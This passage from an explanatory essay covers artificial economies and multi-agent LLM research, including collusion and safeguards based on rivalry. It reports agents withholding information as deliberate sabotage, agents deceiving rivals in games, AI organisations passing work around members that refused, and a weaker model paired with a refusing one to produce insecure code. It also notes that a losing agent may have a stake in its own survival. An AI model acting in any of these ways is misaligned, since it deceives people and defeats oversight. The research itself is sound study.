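Such an agent learns to do at least as well as any guaranteed option it can easily recognise. If it can always choose a guaranteed reward of 0.5, its average reward will approach at least 0.5, so nobody can keep extracting money from it. It also learns when to gamble. Suppose it must choose between a fixed sum and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to take the bet only when the fixed sum is below 0.5. These results again concern the long run, and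 Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their agents could also have the consistent beliefs of a logical inductor.

### Economies that learn to solve problems

Computer scientists had built similar working systems decades earlier. In the 1980s John Holland designed programs made of simple rules that bid for the chance to act and paid the rules that had acted before them. In 1996 Baum developed the idea in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, with a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

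*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in which the agents are short programs that buy and sell control of the whole task. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 10. An agent that can carry out the last step can pay 9 for control and still profit. A second agent that can buy control for less than 9 therefore has a reason to prepare the task for the last step and sell control to the first. An agent that buys control for 8 but leaves the task in a state worth only 3 to the next buyer loses 5. Rich agents create slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system removes agents that run out of money.

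One test required the system to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks, with a reward only for a perfect copy. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, had reported solving such problems at any size, but with rewards for partial progress. The 2000 version of Hayek solved almost all problems with stacks of 200 blocks without those rewards. The best competing method solved stacks of up to eight blocks, on an easier version of the task. It used a hand-written function that counted the correct blocks, as did some of Hayek's runs. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 puzzles from Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam.

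Baum and Durdanovic attribute this success to property rights: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays another receives. When they changed the rules so that agents could create money, the system learned to do that instead of solving problems. When money drained away too fast, only more or less random agents remained. In another trial, the highest bidder had the best chance of winning but could lose, and the system never got past six blocks. The agents were just as selfish in these trials, which is good evidence that the useful behaviour depended on the rules and not on selfishness alone.

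Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a proof that such an economy can serve the whole. They used a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If control is worth 8 to an agent and its rival bids 5, the agent pays 5 however much it bids above that. If the rival bids 9, winning would cost more than control is worth. So each agent does best by bidding its true value. An agent's profit from winning is

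reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes later income count for less. Chang and colleagues show that if every agent bids the long-run reward that the whole system can expect from its action, no agent gains by changing its bid, and the system as a whole acts in the best possible way.

But bad equilibria also exist. Suppose control is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to take over, so the less useful agent stays in control. The formula also allows bubbles. The seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest, so reckless bids make earlier steps look more valuable than they are.

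Chang and colleagues therefore gave every agent a twin that could perform the same action, so that a careless bidder always had a close competitor. In a task that gave a reward only at the end of a chain of steps, systems without twins failed to find the best policy. The most efficient learner combined twins with a rule that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. This system also learned to choose among ready-made skills for moving through two rooms, and adapted to a new goal faster than a single learner using the same skills. In a third task, it rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits until another program could read them, earning an average reward of 0.933 out of 1. The tasks are small, and the proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but not that learning will reach it.

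### Collusion and wealth

Twins help only if they bid against each other. Suppose control is worth 8 to each of two twins and 3 to the nearest rival. If the twins compete, the price rises to 8, but if one agrees to stay out, the other pays 3 and they can share the 5 they save. The agent that did the useful preparation then receives 3 instead of 8. It may lose future auctions to an agent whose work sells for 4, in which case the whole system takes a worse path. The equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

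Collusion is much less of a threat to a logical inductor. Any small group of traders that coordinates its orders amounts to one larger trader, which can't exploit the market either.

A rich trader can distort a market's decisions without any partners. Suppose a company funds a project if its internal prediction market gives it more than a 50% chance of success. The real chance is 30%, but the project's team buys 10,000 shares at an average price of €0.45 and pushes the price above €0.50. The team can expect to lose €1,500 on the shares, but will accept that loss if the project is worth more to its members. Better-informed traders could profit by selling to the team, but they need enough money to bring the price back down.

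The programs in a logical inductor have no projects to protect and no outside income, so one that keeps overpaying runs out of money. A hypothesis with a large outside income could break its promises in every round and still win the next auction.

### Plans that take many steps

Oesterheld and colleagues' agents aim only at the reward for the current decision. Such an agent would not accept a reward of 0.2 today to make 0.9 available tomorrow, unless the reward signal already included credit for the preparation. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that more complex auctions, which sell several decisions together, could overcome this.

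Hayek's agents can be paid for preparatory work only if a later agent recognises its value. To rebuild a stack in the right order, the system may have to take apart blocks that look well placed. An agent that starts doing this goes broke if no other agent knows how to continue. The current owner can keep control by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself, but it can't bid more than its wealth. A company's headquarters, by contrast, can fund a division through several years of losses because it allocates money without an auction. Chang and colleagues' ready-made skills partly solve the problem of funding preparation because each one carries out a whole sequence of moves under a single owner, but someone has to train the skills first.

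### Bets that nothing settles

Unlike a bet on tomorrow's rain, a bet on whether liberty is more important than equality is one that no event will ever settle, so a trader who buys the claim at 0.30 because she thinks it is worth 0.80 will never collect a payout.

A market can still remove some contradictions among such claims. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two mathematical statements that can't be proved individually, though it can be proved that at least one is true. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 0.20 and ten of the other at 0.30 spends 5 and holds shares worth at least 10 in every case consistent with that proof. Under their definition, this is a gain even if neither statement ever pays out. The same reasoning could stop a group from rating liberty above equality, equality above security and security above liberty. But it couldn't determine which should come first, because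 many rankings are consistent.

The learning systems have goals only because their designers chose the reward. Hayek's agents never disagreed about whether copying the stack was worthwhile, because the reward came from outside the system. Two political parties do disagree about what is worthwhile, and nobody outside the state rewards them for the right answer. They could at most learn from prices what a policy would achieve, and they would still need a vote or a bargain to decide whether they want it.

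### Rules that traders can't choose for themselves

Logical inductors, Hayek and the auction among hypotheses let a trader stake no more than its budget or wealth, because a trader that could lose without limit could keep making false promises. Chang and colleagues set no such limit and relied on twins to discourage reckless bids. All four systems enforce every contract. Without enforcement, the seller in the rain example could collect 1.20 and disappear before paying out, and the price would no longer measure what anyone believed.

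One market maker or auctioneer must also deal with everybody. If two factions each ran a market and refused to trade with the other, a bet on rain could cost 0.30 in one market and 0.70 in the other indefinitely, and the agent as a whole would have two conflicting beliefs about rain. The central program also needs more computing power than the traders, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove for their agents. If a hypothesis, their version of a trader, could calculate in advance what the agent would do, it could always recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that promise.

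The programs obey these rules because the software moves the money and they cannot stop it. Parties and company teams can refuse to pay, find money elsewhere or set up a rival market. They would therefore produce coherent prices only if an authority could prevent this, or if each expected to lose more by leaving than by staying.

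## Groups of AI agents that compete or conflict

The traders in those markets were programs that couldn't break the rules. AI agents built on language models are harder to predict, because each reads instructions in ordinary language, decides what to do, and can send messages or run software. Developers now run many of them together, sometimes to cooperate and sometimes to compete. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that such a group could acquire agency that none of its members has. They distinguish two ways this could happen, through emergent capabilities and through emergent goals.

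An *emergent capability* is something a group can do but no member can do alone, such as a termite colony building a mound. An *emergent goal* is one that helps an observer predict what the group does, but not what any single member does. Assuming that a colony has the goal of building a mound helps predict its behavior, but the same assumption about one termite doesn't predict its movements well. Hammond and colleagues imagine a similar case in which each moderation bot on a social network only increases engagement or filters out unpopular content, yet together the bots steadily shift users' political views.

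A group can gain a capability without gaining a goal or, in List's terms, a capacity to act without desires. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Erik Jones and others combined a capable model that refused harmful tasks with a weaker model with fewer restraints. Each model alone produced code with security flaws less than 3% of the time, but the combination did so 43% of the time. The goal came from whoever divided up the task, so the two models were that person's tools and not an agent.

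Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and said in 2025 that they knew of no example of it among agents built on language models. Most experiments since then have given the group a goal and measured how well the group pursued it.

### Automated companies and agent economies

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might advance from human-level general intelligence to systems more capable than large organisations of people. In one route they describe, many AI agents form group agents, such as fully automated corporations. Following List and Pettit, they suggest that these corporations may have beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. The members could be copies of one model and exchange information very quickly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need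 fewer layers of management.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that human-level general intelligence could first appear in a group of AI agents, which they call a *patchwork*. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinator writes a financial report that no member could have produced alone. They expect such networks to grow because the most powerful models cost too much for most tasks. There might be no clear moment when a network becomes generally intelligent, so they recommend tracking which tasks only groups can solve and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

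The report-writing agents show an emergent capability, but their goal comes from the customer. Tomašev and colleagues also describe agent economies, in which each agent follows its own incentives and prices coordinate them. A translation market might achieve more than any single translator and still have no goal of its own. An automated corporation is more likely to be a group agent, because it would have targets and a procedure for turning its members' work into collective decisions.

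*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether they are designed or arise spontaneously, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy. It argues that current trends lead to a vast economy that nobody designed and that is probably open to the human one. These papers offer forecasts, so experiments are needed to test whether real groups of agents hold together well enough to pursue anything.

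### Ten guessers and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum of the guesses must match a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 63. If they all guess 6, the total of 60 is too low, and if they all respond by guessing 7, the total of 70 is too high. Agents that reason identically could go back and forth like this indefinitely. To succeed, they must start making different guesses from one another, for instance with three guessing 7 and seven guessing 6.

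Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the rest, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but the groups' behavior did. Agents with personas more often developed stable differences in how they guessed, and the extra instruction strengthened this. The current guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the whole group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of individuals into an integrated, goal-directed unit.

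The evidence for such a change is less clear than this conclusion suggests. One of his tests checked whether the group's total error predicted its own later values better than the separate guesses did. Only about 3.5% of groups passed individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the positive result depended on combining all the groups. The extra instruction seemed to improve success indirectly, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Three other large models gave broadly similar results, but a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop oscillating.

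The groups pursued a goal, since their totals moved towards the target. But every member had that goal from the start, so the groups developed a division of labour rather than a shared goal. The agents also found the game difficult even though it involved no conflict.

### Bad will or bad communication

When a group of agents fails, it is often hard to tell whether its members were in conflict or confused. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of work by seven popular multi-agent systems and found 14 kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises these as faulty design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Misalignment covers both conflicting objectives and breakdowns in communication, so a count of such failures doesn't show how many came from conflict. *The Six Sigma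 Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models won't be enough, because even an organisation of sophisticated individuals can fail if its structure is flawed.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between agents that "fail incompetently" because they are unreliable and agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals in ways that harm the group. Real failures can have several interacting causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure.

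An experiment can separate these causes by removing one of them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model play a 20-round game. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept it too. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue, though its payoff came only from the tasks it completed itself.

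The researchers then automated half of the exchange. In one version, software made every request, so the agents mainly had to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit their work. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of what perfect cooperation achieves, rounded to whole numbers, for six of the eight models:

| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
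|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The copies of o3 could do the work when they received the information they needed, but they rarely gave each other enough of it. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both versions, so it had trouble with the work as well as with sharing. A small bonus for sharing improved the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of those that struggled with the work.

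Yadav and colleagues describe some of the withholding as sabotage and report that agents' private reasoning contained deliberate decisions not to help, though they admit that such reasoning may only rationalise a choice. The model o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, but its output collapsed when software made the requests. A flood of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, so low output in that version may not always mean that an agent was unwilling to help.

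The ten copies of Gemini behaved roughly like a single agent pursuing revenue. The ten copies of o3 completed only about a sixth of the tasks that would be expected of such an agent. Within each group, the members were identical and had the same instructions, so a shared goal and design were not enough to ensure that a group acted as one agent.

### When one agent pays and another benefits

Conflict arises when an action helps the group but leaves the agent that takes it worse off. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this with a two-agent game. An agent can answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward, plus a fee k, to discover a hidden danger in the other agent's case. It can then warn the other agent. If both agents' final choices are safe, they share 1 point.

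To isolate the incentive, Malenfant first replaced the partner with a script, so that investigating always led to success. An agent with share α of the team's point then gains by investigating only if

α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, an agent's share must be above 45%. An agent with a 40% share would get 0.40 from the team's success but lose 0.45, even though the team would gain more than twice the agent's loss.

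Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol always investigated when doing so would raise its overall payoff by 0.05, and never when doing so would lower it by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated in 14.8% of the cases with a 0.05 loss. Fable 5, another Claude model, investigated in 97.9% of all the cases in which it stood to lose. The models almost always understood the payoffs, so they differed in their choices rather than their arithmetic. In some of their explanations, Opus and Fable put the other agent's safety above their own loss.

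The results changed when two copies of a model played the complete game. Two self-interested players could sustain mutual investigation only up to a fee of 0.15, while a single agent that controlled both players and wanted the highest total score would keep investigating until the fee reached 0.30. Copies of Sol investigated 98.9% of the time at 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40, so they acted more like a single agent than like two self-interested players. Copies of Fable investigated only 5.6% of the time at 0.15 and never achieved team success at any fee, which nobody could have predicted from how generously one Fable agent treated a scripted partner.

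Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while investigations fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The rewritten instructions exploited the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. The team had seemed to want safety, but it was only avoiding the most attractive option. The one-agent test avoids this kind of mistake by changing the situation as well as recording successes.

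Private aims can also disrupt a shared task. *EnactToM* (2026) tested agents that had to act on objects such as a fridge. With only a shared aim, they usually failed because a useful fact never reached the right partner. When they also had private aims, some damaged the shared plan, and others revealed their aims so early that their partners could block them. Private aims did not always lower scores, perhaps because they gave an agent a clearer plan. But scores on the hard tasks were very low (Kimi-K2.5 reached 9.3% on those with mixed motives), so the shared aim predicted little of what these groups achieved.

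Agents whose goals are entirely opposed may have no goal as a group. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes games in which agents claimed false identities and invented stories to eliminate their rivals. Each player in these games had a goal, but the players had none as a group.

### An organisation that works around refusals

A group can also pursue its assigned goal further than one of its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, they advised a business in a situation based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful. In the other two, they built software, such as a system that recommends news articles.

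Across these tasks, organisations built from Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents at business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured by how well the work followed the model's published guidelines. Part of the reason is that single agents refused more often, but after the researchers removed refusals, the difference in the consulting tasks was still 2.27 points on a seven-point scale, down from 2.92. AI graders assigned these scores, and people who rated 74 of the proposals also found a gap.

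When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed the work among themselves. The objectors were therefore not veto players in Tsebelis's sense. Shen and colleagues also found that agents working on narrow parts of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task. An observer could therefore predict these organisations' behaviour better from the client's goal than from a typical member's scruples. The goal came from the client's request rather than emerging from the group, but the organisation gave it more weight than a single agent did.

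### Would rivalry make AI systems safe?

If disagreement prevented AI systems from acting together, developers could use it as a safeguard. Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on future technology, is the best-known defender of this idea. He proposed in 2019 that very capable AI could consist of many services with limited tasks instead of one general agent, and argued in 2022 that people could prevent such systems from colluding. In outline, the argument runs:

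1. People can get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate systems with limited tasks.
2. Separate systems will act as one agent against people's interests only if they collude.
3. Collusion is fragile when the systems differ in design and goals, share no memory, and gain by exposing each other.
4. People can create and maintain those conditions.
5. Therefore, people can have very capable AI without its acting as one agent against their interests.

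Tomašev and colleagues expect cheap specialists to do most of the work, which fits the claim that many limited systems could be enough. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues add that people can restrict each specialist, check what passes between them, and isolate a faulty one. But something has to divide up the work. Hyland and colleagues warn that if this requires a coordinator with full access to every tool and all information, the designers have rebuilt the single general agent at a higher level.

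Rivalry alone does not prevent collusion. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment with simulated markets in which severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Rules that the system enforced cut this to 5.6%, while a written instruction not to collude did not reliably reduce it. The same paper notes that language models from different families are still alike, so buying systems from several developers may produce less diversity than it appears to.

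A group can also do harm without every member taking part. In the organisations Shen and colleagues studied, the work continued without the agents that refused. Disagreement is a safeguard only if the objectors can stop the others or alert someone who can.

A deeper problem is that separate systems can act as one without colluding. Suppose an online shop runs twenty marketing agents from different developers. They exchange no messages, and each would prefer the others to be switched off. Every week a program gives most of the advertising budget to the agents that raised sales most. When customers start ignoring emails, the program shifts money from agents that rely on email to agents that offer discounts. If a regulator then bans the discounts, the program shifts the money to agents that raise sales in other ways.

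An observer could predict the shop's marketing well by supposing that the shop wants sales, much as one could predict the choices of the company whose board always funds the more profitable project. Competition has kept the marketing agents from colluding, but they still form a collective agent because they all depend on one budget. Collusion would make the shop less of an agent in this sense. If the marketing agents agreed to split the budget equally and do very little, their work would no longer serve the goal of higher sales.

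Drexler's defenders can reply that they want this kind of arrangement, because the owner chose the goal and can read and change the program that allocates the budget. That reply holds if sales are a good measure of what the owner wants. But if frightening elderly customers sells the most, the program will give the budget to whichever agent does it, even though nobody decided that the shop should frighten anyone. Adding more varied rivals makes it more likely that one will find such a tactic. So rivalry offers some protection against conspiracies between systems, but much less against a harmful goal built into the procedure they share.

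### Where the comparison with states and companies fails

Shared procedures can bind rivals within states and companies, but AI agents differ from their members in ways that affect whether the same procedures would work.

Unlike people in an organisation, AI agents can be copies of each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies to have fewer conflicting aims, but copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies that overlook the same faults will all miss it 10% of the time, and neither a vote nor a debate between them will help. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much identical models can gain from working together.

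Copies of a model don't coordinate automatically either, as the o3 groups showed. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four copies of a Qwen model each had the right to read one message and could transfer that right to another copy. In about a third of runs, one copy collected enough reading rights to see every fact and became a hub. But waiting and negotiating made these self-organised groups process as much text as about 21 agents working independently, twice as much as a group whose designers had chosen the hub in advance. All the copies had the same goal of finding the right answer, so the extra processing came from organising rather than conflict.

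Copying also changes what happens to losers. In Przeworski's account, a defeated party accepts the result because it may win next time. A losing AI agent may not get another chance, because its operator can delete it and replace it with a copy of the winner. An agent that cares about its own future therefore has less reason than a political party to accept defeat, and one that doesn't care has no reason to follow the rules for a chance to win later.

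Fast communication could make an AI group more coherent than a government. In 1962, American officials held different information and argued over who should act on it, but an AI coordinator might read every report itself. The same speed also helps errors spread. Genewein and colleagues mention corrupt members that mislead the rest and cascades of persuasion, in which agents convince one another in turn. A false message could reach every agent in a group before a person had read it, whereas voters and opposition parties have years to notice a government's mistakes.

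Unlike companies, AI groups also lack independent courts and owners. Two firms that disagree about a contract can go to a judge who works for neither. Rival agents inside one AI system usually depend on a single operator, who writes the rules, settles disputes and can change the rules or decisions at any time. This makes the rules easy to enforce, as in Baum and Durdanovic's artificial economy. But it removes the protection Madison wanted, because no other branch can resist the operator if the operator's goal is harmful or someone else takes over the role.

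An agent economy that spans many firms has the opposite weakness, since no operator can bind everyone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose running such markets in closed environments, with controlled access to outside data and human checks before any output affects the real world. They also warn that it may be hard to say who is accountable when many agents contribute to a harm. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can act as moral agents or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. Without such an arrangement, people harmed by a group of AI agents with several owners might find that no one is responsible for the group as a whole, whereas Sears's creditors could pursue one company for the debts of its quarrelling units.
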